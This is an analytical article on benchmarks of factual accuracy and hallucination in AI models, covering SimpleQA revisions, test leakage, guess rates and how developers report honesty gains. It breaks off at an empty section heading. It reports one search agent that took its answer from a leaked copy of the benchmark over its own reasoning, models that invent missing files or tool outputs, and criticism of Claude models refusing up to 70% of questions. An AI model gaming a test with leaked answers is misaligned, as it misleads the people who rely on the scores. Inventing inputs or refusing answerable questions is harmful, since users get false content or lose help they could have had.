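In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000. They found much repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also tracked how each step changed the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct.

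| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites use controls on AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
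| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Few of the 3,326 discarded questions were faulty. Haas and colleagues removed only 145 because of conflicting sources, but that was 12% of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, four times OpenAI's estimate. Their standard was probably stricter, since they looked for any source that disagreed. Their earlier steps may also have raised the share of bad questions. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Three good models are all likely to be marked wrong on a question if its reference answer is wrong.

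The grading rules also changed. The original prompt required numbers to match the reference to its last significant figure. An answer of 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 therefore counted as wrong, because the reference was 8,282. The new reference accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Accepting ranges, with no questions removed, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points.

The new prompt also includes instructions for the grader to ignore extra detail and to mark an answer as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one. Haas and colleagues had graded the same answers ten times with the old prompt and found that the grades for hedged answers like these were often inconsistent. Changing a grade from "incorrect" to "not attempted" lowers both the share of all questions graded incorrect and the guess rate, even though the model's answer is the same.

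### The same models on both versions

Haas and colleagues ran 13 models on both versions, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The average score barely changed, because cleaning made the test easier while favoring hard questions made it harder. Individual models' scores changed by up to 4.4 points. The last four changes below are statistically significant.

| Model | F1 on SimpleQA | F1 on SimpleQA Verified | Change |
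|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | +1.8 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 51.9 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 | +2.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scores higher than o4-mini on the original test but lower on the corrected one. GPT-5 improves on GPT-4o by 12.1 points on the original and 17.4 on the corrected version.

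The way the questions were selected is a likely reason. GPT-4o was one of the three models whose failures guided the choice of questions, and the two Claude models are closely related to another of the three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Building a test from conversations in which an older model erred has a similar effect. Selection may not be the whole explanation, because the corrected version also has fewer questions about dates, which some models may answer less well than others.

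### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3

Google switched versions in its published results. In its June 2025 table for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind listed a score of 54.0% on the original SimpleQA. In November, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, "showing great progress on factual accuracy".

Comparing Google's two figures, which come from different versions of the test, gives a gain of 18.1 points. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 54.5% on the corrected version, so the like-for-like gain is 17.6 points. The error is small here because the two versions happen to be about equally hard for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

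Combining the series is riskier for other models. GPT-4o's accuracy was 38.2% in OpenAI's 2024 results and 34.4% in Google's results on SimpleQA Verified, which looks like a loss of knowledge. The June table lists o4-mini at 19.3%, a figure Google took from OpenAI, while Haas and colleagues measured 23.0% on the corrected version, which looks like an improvement. Neither difference shows that the model changed. The grader and settings may also have differed, so the question set may not explain the whole gap.

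An accuracy of 72.1% also doesn't mean a hallucination rate of 27.9%, because the remainder includes abstentions. The difference is probably small for Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions in tests by Haas and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google based on Gemini 3 Pro, declined only 2% when given only the question, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. If Gemini 3 Pro declined about as often, it was wrong on roughly 26% of all questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82%, so its accuracy alone is almost no guide to how often it hallucinates. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction to guess, which cut average abstention from 15% to under 1%, and retired its older scores.

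Later Google model cards add little to the series. The results tables in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) include neither version of SimpleQA. The cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, from July to September 2026, don't list factual accuracy among the areas tested. This is weak evidence that Google didn't test it, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) doesn't list it either, and Google published a SimpleQA Verified score for that model.

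### How answers leak

Leaked answers can reach a model most directly through training on the test file. OpenAI posted all the SimpleQA questions and answers on GitHub in late 2024, and other people have uploaded copies to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff is January 2025, after the release, so its training data could have included the file, but the dates don't show that it did. SimpleQA Verified is newer but gives little protection because its questions come from the original file.

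A model can also train on pages that quote the test, such as papers, blog posts and discussions of amusing mistakes. These are harder to filter out. Some benchmark authors include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find and exclude copies. But Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found in *Search-Time Data Contamination* that people who re-uploaded two other benchmarks had sometimes removed the string.

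A model with web access can find the answers during the test, even if it never saw them in training. One agent that Han and colleagues tested worked out its own answer to a question, found a different answer in an uploaded copy of the benchmark, and gave the one from the copy. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* describes another route, in which search agents leave traces on the web that later agents can find.

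### Why leaked answers look like knowledge

In mathematics, researchers can catch memorization by changing the numbers in a problem. A model that has memorized the answer instead of learning the method will probably fail the new version. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* describes a study in which Qwen2.5 models improved on a well-known public test, but the same training methods failed on newly written problems.

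Factual questions test recall rather than a method, so rewording them probably won't expose a model that learned the answers from the test file. For example, a model that learned from the SimpleQA file that Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 gives the same answer as one that learned it from an encyclopedia. In a sense it knows the fact, but its score is misleading because the score is supposed to represent thousands of other obscure facts, and the model has learned only the ones on the test.

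Even if a test never leaks, questions about a fixed set of facts can get easier as developers train on more of the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which addresses this problem in tests of web research, took search tools away from eleven models, and they still scored surprisingly well, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. Those scores reflect real knowledge, but it may not extend to questions outside the benchmark.

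One way to separate the two is to ask about similar facts outside the test. *ConStat* (2024) applies this idea more generally by comparing a model's benchmark performance with its performance on reworded questions, new questions of the same kind and other benchmarks. For SimpleQA, a tester could ask about Colombian municipalities that aren't in the file. If a model knows the founding dates of most of the 119 municipalities in the file but few of the others, it has probably seen the test. The new questions would have to be equally hard, which is difficult to guarantee for obscure facts.

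### What leaked answers do to each rate

Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and 450 incorrectly, and abstains on 150. Its successor is no better, but has seen the answers to a random 200 of the questions. On average, the older model would have got 80 of those right and 90 wrong, and abstained on 30. The successor gets all 200 right.

| Measure | Before the leak | After the leak |
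|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong and abstained | 400, 450, 150 | 520, 360, 120 |
| Error share of all questions | 45% | 36% |
| Error share of attempts | 53% | 41% |
| Guess rate | 75% | 75% |

The developer could use the first rate to report a 20% reduction in hallucinations. The guess rate doesn't change, because a random leak removes the same fraction of wrong answers as of abstentions.

An unchanged guess rate doesn't prove a leak, because a model that learned the same 200 facts without one would produce identical numbers. A falling guess rate doesn't rule out a leak either, because the leaked questions may not be a random sample. People who write about hallucinations tend to quote questions that a model got wrong. If the older model had answered all 200 leaked questions incorrectly, wrong answers would fall to 250 and the guess rate to 62.5%.

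From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the share of SimpleQA Verified questions not answered correctly fell from 45.5% to 27.9%. By the same arithmetic, for leaked answers alone to explain this drop, they would have had to cover about 39% of the questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed. That is possible in principle, since a single public file contains all the answers.

Google's results on another test make it less likely that leaked answers explain the gain on SimpleQA Verified. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced FACTS Parametric, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, in December, after Gemini 3 Pro's release. Google DeepMind reported 35% fewer errors on it for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to the 39% reduction on SimpleQA Verified. Training on a public copy of SimpleQA would be unlikely to produce such a similar gain on questions that weren't yet public. But Google built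 FACTS Parametric itself and kept only questions that were challenging for models, so this isn't fully independent evidence.

### How much leakage researchers have found

The best direct measurement of leakage on a factual test covers answers found by searching. In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues ran three of Perplexity's search agents on all of SimpleQA and checked every source the agents retrieved. Between 43 and 52 of the 4,326 questions, or about 1%, led an agent to a copy of SimpleQA on Hugging Face. The 3% figure in their summary covers three benchmarks, of which SimpleQA had the lowest rate.

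The leaked answers had a tiny effect on the SimpleQA score. Two of the agents got every leaked question right, about seven percentage points better than on the rest. This adds less than a tenth of a point to the total score because only 1.2% of the questions were leaked, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. By comparison, search itself more than doubled the accuracy of Perplexity's most thorough agent.

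This probably understates the leakage, because the check recognized only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages published before SimpleQA's release, scores fell, which could mean that later pages also contained leaked answers. But the date filter was imperfect, and some of the later pages were presumably ordinary sources. The agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Leakage through search doesn't affect SimpleQA scores from models without web access.

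There is much less evidence on training. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified. It lists the model at 49%, nine points above an Alibaba model from two months earlier. The newer model may simply know more, so the gap doesn't show how much any leak raised its score.

Figures for some other benchmarks are larger. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested search agents on six sets of mostly medical questions and found that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. An agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical exam dataset. Older tests leaked more, probably because people had more time to copy them, so SimpleQA's 1% may have grown since 2025.

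To find test questions that may have leaked into training data, researchers often search the web for the questions' wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and flagged 13.8% as leaked. It estimates that leaks add about 5.4 points to accuracy in science and mathematics, but it calculates this by multiplying accuracy by the leak rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, without comparing models that had and hadn't seen the questions. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that leaked questions raised scores on two other multiple-choice tests but made little difference on MMLU. Searching for wording is even less informative for SimpleQA because its answers are supposed to be on the web.

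Planting a wrong answer is a more telling method. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) gives an agent either the correct value or a matched incorrect one during a task, and checks whether its score follows the correct one. SimpleQA's faulty reference answers could similarly help show whether a model was trained on the test. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 3%, the original file contains roughly 130 flawed questions, some of which probably list a wrong answer. A model that had learned the facts elsewhere would usually contradict those answers, while one that had memorized the file would repeat them. A few matches would prove little, because the model could have learned from the same mistaken web page that the trainer used. But a model that scored well above 97% on the original test without web access would have to match many of its mistakes.

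## Knowledge and abstention in Anthropic's Claude system cards

A model can make fewer errors on a test because it has learned the test's answers or gained more knowledge in general, without becoming more willing to say "I don't know". A falling error rate is therefore weak evidence that a developer has taught its model to admit ignorance. This matters for Anthropic because it calls honesty a core training objective for its Claude models.

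Anthropic's early announcements show that a model can make fewer errors by abstaining more or by knowing more. In November 2023 it reported that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 and was much more likely to admit uncertainty than to give a wrong answer. In March 2024 it emphasized knowledge, reporting that Claude 3 Opus gave about twice as many correct answers as Claude 2.1 to hard open-ended questions, and fewer wrong ones.

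### What the cards tested

Three tests of factual recall appear in several of Anthropic's later cards: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, and 100Q-Hard. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, covers economically relevant subjects, and 100Q-Hard is an internal set of obscure questions written by people. Anthropic has also used ECLeKTic, Google's set of questions in 12 languages. Other tests check whether a model treats an invented concept as real (a false premise), or makes up the contents of a missing file or the output of a tool it doesn't have (missing inputs).

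| Card | Tests | Settings and grader | Older models compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, false premises | No tools; with and without up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning; Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 as graders | Opus 4.1 and other Claude models | Most right answers; wrong answers similar on two recall tests and higher on SimpleQA Verified |
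| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same, plus part of ECLeKTic | No tools; up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning; grader not named | Opus 4.5 and other Claude models | Highest scores for right minus wrong answers |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The same three recall tests, all of ECLeKTic, harder false premises, missing inputs | No tools; grader not named | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Highest scores for right minus wrong answers; fewest invented inputs |
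| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Factual recall, missing inputs | No tools on missing inputs | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | More right answers, but more invention when a reference was missing |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AA-Omniscience, public questions only | No web access; grader not named | Mythos 5 and other Claude models | More right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5 |

Anthropic used Sonnet 4 to grade 100Q-Hard for the Opus 4.5 card and Sonnet 4.5 to grade the other two recall tests. Changing the grader could move hedged answers between the "wrong" and "unsure" categories.

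Anthropic changed two of the tests within months. Opus 4.6 scored above 96% on the false-premises test in February. Its April score was 76.0%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web guide to the Mythos Preview card. The score fell because Anthropic had made the test harder, not because the model had become less honest. The old version no longer separated Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic warned that the new figures weren't comparable with earlier ones. Anthropic also added translated questions to ECLeKTic, which are harder than the original-language questions it had used before.

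Learning to recognize invented concepts could also worsen a model's false-premise score. Anthropic counts a model as dishonest only if it rejects an invented concept when asked about it directly but answers as if the concept were real when a question assumes it exists. A model that accepted every invented concept as real would therefore get a perfect score.

The missing-input test favored newer models. In April, Mythos Preview avoided inventing results on 84.8% of prompts that called for an unavailable tool, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed in the card that it had picked the prompts because Opus 4.6 hallucinated on them. The older and smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 61.8%, which suggests that much of the 59-point gap comes from the choice of prompts.

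Anthropic sells several lines of models at once, so it isn't always obvious which model is the predecessor. Anthropic describes Opus 5, from July 2026, as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 but no more capable overall than Fable 5, which came out a month earlier. According to the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 is also more prone to hallucinations than Fable 5. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored higher on AA-Omniscience than every Claude model except Mythos 5. That is an improvement over Opus 5, the previous release, but a slight decline, within the margin of error, from its direct predecessor, Mythos 5.

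### Knowing more and declining more

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly can be split into two factors:

wrong answers = share of questions not answered correctly × guess rate

The first factor falls when a model knows more. The second falls when it declines more of the questions it can't answer correctly.

OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA results include all the figures needed for three Claude models, which Wei and colleagues tested on the same questions with the same grader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was Anthropic's next model after the Claude 3 family.

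| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 20% | −13.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 48% | −13.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 51% | −7.2 |

Wrong answers fell by 0.8 points from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the newer model had guessed as often as the older one when it didn't have the right answer, its greater knowledge would have cut wrong answers by 2.6 points, to 34.3%. But it guessed slightly more often, which added back 1.8 points.

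The opposite happened between OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. Accuracy slipped slightly, so the entire 49-point fall in wrong answers came from abstaining more.

This split is only approximate, because accuracy depends on caution as well as knowledge. A cautious model withholds some answers it would have got right. The best-guess experiment by Kalai and colleagues implies that GPT-5-mini had withheld about six right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions. Requiring both models to answer every question would give a better comparison of what they know.

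### What right minus wrong hides

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic adopted the "net score", right answers minus wrong answers, as a primary metric. Its reason was that the score rewards a model for abstaining instead of guessing. This is an advantage over accuracy. The net score corresponds to a threshold of 50% in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, so a guess raises the expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

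Two models that behave differently can have nearly the same net score. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus have almost equal net scores in the table, although Opus gave nearly twice as many wrong answers. From Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the net score improved by 6.4 points while wrong answers rose from 19.3% to 36.1%. Someone who saw only the net scores could easily assume that the newer model hallucinated less.

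Anthropic wrote in the cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that the highest net scores indicated "better calibration than previous models". Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and a net score doesn't measure that. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the other 20 wrongly, without ever expressing doubt. Another answers 50 correctly and declines the 50 it doesn't know. The first has a net score of 60 and the second only 50, although the second always recognizes when it doesn't know the answer.

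Mythos 5.1's net score on AA-Omniscience, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57. A model could get this score with no wrong answers (57% right and 43% abstained) or with 21.5% wrong (78.5% right and no abstentions). Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by printing the breakdown beside the score and stating that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5, which raised both its right and its wrong answers.

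Other people's summaries of a card can omit the breakdown. On 100Q-Hard, *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Mythos Preview 60.1% right and 12.9% unsure, which leaves 27.0% wrong. For Opus 4.6 it gives only the share of right answers, 41%. Since Opus 4.6 had the lower net score, its share of wrong answers could be anywhere from 8% to 59%. A reader of the guide can't tell whether Mythos Preview makes more or fewer false statements than Opus 4.6 on this test.

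### How much credit honesty training deserves

Honesty training aims to change what a model does when it doesn't know an answer, while a larger model or more training data changes how often that happens. Either change helps users who ask about facts the model knows, but those who ask about an obscure village or a small private company benefit only if the model has become more willing to decline.

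Mythos Preview's guess rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, varied widely between tests. On 100Q-Hard, it didn't get 39.9% of the questions right and answered 27.0% wrongly, a guess rate of 68%. On ECLeKTic, 12.1% of its answers were wrong and 55.2% were unsure, a guess rate of 18%. ECLeKTic draws its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, which may make it easier for the model to detect gaps in its knowledge. Whatever the reason, a low guess rate on one test is weak evidence that a model generally abstains rather than guesses.

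The amount of reasoning can also change how often a model abstains, without any new training. With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before answering, Opus 4.5 gave fewer "unsure" responses on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. When Anthropic encouraged Opus 4.6 to put in even more effort, the model gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score fell. In one human evaluation of which model was more honest, Anthropic allowed Opus 4.6 up to 64,000 tokens of thinking instead of 16,000, and warned that this could confound comparisons with other models. A developer that changed this setting between cards might attribute the resulting difference to training.

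Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on a different test, in which prompts referred to something that wasn't there, such as an attachment the user had forgotten to include. It avoided inventing the missing item 82% of the time, compared with 94% for Mythos Preview, so it failed three times as often. With 500 prompts, that difference is far too large to be chance. Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, which also gave it more right answers to knowledge questions. On prompts that called for an unavailable tool, the two models scored about the same, at 87% and 85%.

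Mythos 5.1 complicates that explanation. It abstains even less than Mythos 5 on factual questions. But in Anthropic's automated audit, which had other models probe it in about 4,100 investigations, it misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous models did. The audit and the 500 prompts are different tests, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that how often a model answers factual questions and how often it invents inputs can change independently.

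The word "hallucination" can obscure this difference. In its discussion of the audit, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 "hallucinates less than previously released models", but a few pages later it reported that the model gives more wrong answers to factual questions than Mythos 5. Both statements can be true. Anthropic's summary for Sonnet 5 described hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. That description alone doesn't show whether the model invented fewer facts or fewer inputs, or whether it knew more or declined more.

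### OpenAI's tests of Claude

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, without web access. Its two hallucination tests were SimpleQA and a set of requests for facts about people, such as a birth date or a short biography. In the second test, OpenAI counted a response as a hallucination if it contained any errors.

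The Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, and they had very low hallucination rates on the questions about people. o3 and o4-mini refused far less often, almost ten times less on those questions. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models, but also more false ones. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, did best on that test.

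ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* quotes TechCrunch as saying that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions "when they were unsure of the correct answer". OpenAI was describing how often the models refused on the tests, though the quote could be read as meaning 70% of the questions on which they were unsure.

OpenAI credited the Claude models with being aware of their uncertainty, but concluded that refusing so often limits their usefulness. It added that their accuracy was still low on the questions they did answer. On SimpleQA, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

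That last result supports part of OpenAI's criticism. If Claude could have answered as many questions correctly as o3 and had mostly declined the ones it would have got wrong, its remaining answers should have been more reliable than o3's. Either it could answer fewer questions correctly, or it was not very good at choosing which to decline. OpenAI also gives an example of what a user can lose when a model declines: Opus 4 said it had no reliable information about Sarah Fisher Ames, a sculptor known for her busts of Abraham Lincoln, while o3 wrote a biography that OpenAI presents as correct.

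As with o1 and o3, whether the refusals were worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose both models give one wrong answer for every right one. If o3 answers all 100 questions and Claude answers 30, o3 gets 50 right and 50 wrong, while Claude gets 15 right and 15 wrong. Right answers minus wrong answers is zero for both, so Claude does better if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. In ordinary use, a model that detects that it lacks an answer can also search the web, and OpenAI notes that browsing makes these tests almost trivial.

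The results on music questions strengthen the case for abstention. Opus 4 refused 62% of them and got half of the rest right, giving 19 right and 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got only a quarter of the rest right, giving about 5 right and 14 wrong. Sonnet 4 therefore made fewer false statements than Opus 4, although its answers were half as likely to be right. With three wrong answers for every right one, it still answered music questions too often. Both models refused only about a third of questions about history, where all the tested models did relatively well, so their refusals followed difficulty to some extent.

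OpenAI was itself moving toward more abstention with gpt-5-thinking-mini, released earlier that August, and its researchers argued in September for changing how tests score "I don't know". This makes it hard to treat a high refusal rate as a defect in itself, though the criticism of Claude could still be right, since a model can abstain too much.

Claude refused some questions for reasons other than uncertainty. Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to name the building where a well-known YouTuber got married, a question that Opus 4 answered correctly. When asked for the title of the second video ever uploaded to YouTube, Opus 4 explained that the video is difficult to identify, and the grader marked this correct. Because the first response counts as an abstention and the second as a correct answer, even a full breakdown is an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge and of when it abstains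 out of uncertainty.

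## Independent tests by Artificial Analysis and Vectara

Even when OpenAI tested Claude, a developer chose the tests. Artificial Analysis and Vectara make none of the models discussed so far, and each runs its own hallucination test on models from many companies. The models' developers can't choose the questions or which older model a new one is compared with. But both companies have revised their tests, so two figures from the same leaderboard may not be comparable.

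### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources, then to rewrite or remove ambiguous ones. For example, GPT-5 revised a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough. This should bias the test less against any one company's older models than building it from that company's past errors would.

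The models answer without web access or other tools. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, which may matter a great deal for some models. Without that advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2% of SimpleQA Verified questions in Epoch AI's test. On AA-Omniscience it had a net score of 33 and a guess rate of 50%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). These figures imply it got about 55% of the questions right, with the rest split evenly between wrong answers and abstentions or partial answers. The tests use different questions, but the advice probably explains part of the gap in how often the model abstained.

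The grading rules are more lenient on hedged answers than the original SimpleQA rules. In one of the grader's examples, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and the answer is graded as not attempted.

A model can have a low guess rate while knowing very little. In September 2026, a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest guess rate on the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues created, at 1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Its net score of 43 implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which gives a guess rate of roughly 73%.

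### Why GPT-5.5 could improve and still guess

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet recorded on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but its guess rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder concluded that GPT-5.5 looked more like a step backward than forward in admitting uncertainty when appropriate. In the same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 made fewer false claims than GPT-5.4 in conversations where users had flagged errors.

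Both results can be true because the guess rate excludes the questions a model gets right. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or 37% of all questions. A model with 30% accuracy and just as many wrong answers would have a guess rate of only 53% (37 out of 70). It would seem much less inclined to guess, although it made as many false statements and gave about half as many right answers.

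GPT-5.5 also gained 14 points over GPT-5.4 on this benchmark, mostly from better recall. If those are points of net score and GPT-5.4 had the same guess rate of 86%, it would have got about 49% of the questions right and 43% wrong. The share of attempted answers that were wrong would then have fallen from 47% to 39%, making each answer about 16% less likely to be false, even though the model guessed just as often when it lacked the answer. That is a smaller reduction than the 23% OpenAI apparently meant, but OpenAI counted claims in full ChatGPT responses, where a model can leave out facts it doubts.

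The independent result is still a serious criticism of GPT-5.5. The model gave about two more right answers and 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also did no better than GPT-5.4 on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that make no logical sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in code will affect customer retention. Both GPT models clearly objected to about 45% of them. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power, objected to about 35%, though a ten-point gap on 100 questions could be due to chance.

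Outside tests can also expose behavior that a developer's chosen measure leaves out. For example, Google advertised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified but not how often it guessed. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the guess rate on AA-Omniscience fell by 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model's rate was about 50%, so Gemini 3 Pro's must have been about 88%.

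### Guess rates in late 2026

Outside tests sometimes support the developer's claims. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guess rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort, while accuracy rose by four points. If Astra's accuracy was between 50% and 65%, its wrong answers as a share of all questions also fell by about half. OpenAI had reported "substantially fewer" errors for Astra on flagged conversations, where the choice of prompts could have favored the new model. AA-Omniscience doesn't use those conversations, so its results are good evidence that at least part of the improvement was real.

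The table below adds later results from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Month | Test version | Reasoning effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 1 | Max | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 1 | Max | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 1.1 | Max | 50% |
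| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 1.1 | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 1.1 | High | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 1.1 | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 1.1 | Max | 55% |

Google's models now guess far less than their main rivals. Carbon's hallucination rate is nearly three times Argon's, but the difference is small as a share of all questions. If each model answered half the questions correctly, Argon would give wrong answers to 2% of all questions and Carbon to 5.5%, compared with almost 30% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

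In the table, the rate for OpenAI's flagship rose from 51% in September to 59% in November. Artificial Analysis changed the test in between, so the increase doesn't show that the flagship started guessing more.

### Gemini 4 Argon before and after the new version

The same change probably explains why a secondary tracker of benchmark results listed Argon's guess rate as 15.1% in October and 4.3% in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on September 30, tested the model at high reasoning effort, the highest setting available. Artificial Analysis listed the same setting in late October, so a different reasoning level is an unlikely cause.

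However, the test was new. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores "are not directly comparable with v1". The new version arrived with an update to the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 dates to October 27 in *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). Two days later, another Chinese news site, 虎嗅网, was already giving Argon's rate as 4% in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). Google could also have updated the model after the September test, when only selected users had access, but there is no sign that it did.

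Removing easy questions can't have caused the drop by itself, because deleting questions that a model gets right doesn't change its guess rate. Correcting faulty questions could have had a large effect, because a cautious model makes so few real errors that correct answers marked wrong are a large share of its total. Take 1,000 questions that Argon didn't get credit for, including 151 where its answer was marked wrong. If 113 of those answers were actually right and the corrected test accepts them, 38 wrong answers remain among 887 questions, a rate of 4.3%. The same correction would lower a rate of 51% only to about 45%.

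This would explain the whole drop only if about 5% of all the original questions were faulty in this way, assuming Argon missed 45% of them. That is plausible, given OpenAI's estimate of 3% for SimpleQA and the larger share that Google's researchers found. Alternatively, Argon may abstain more readily on the new questions. In either case, a change of test could have cut one model's published rate by more than 70% while barely affecting another's.

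Secondary reports can add errors. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a rate less than half the 11% reported in October. The 4.2% figure may be Argon's. It could also be Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions, since a model with 62% accuracy misses 38% of questions, and 11% of those is about 4.2% of the total.

Version changes also affect scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines AA-Omniscience with tests of other abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 in April and 30 in September. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tied at 53 in September, but after the October update Astra scored 57 and Argon 50.

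### Vectara's summaries

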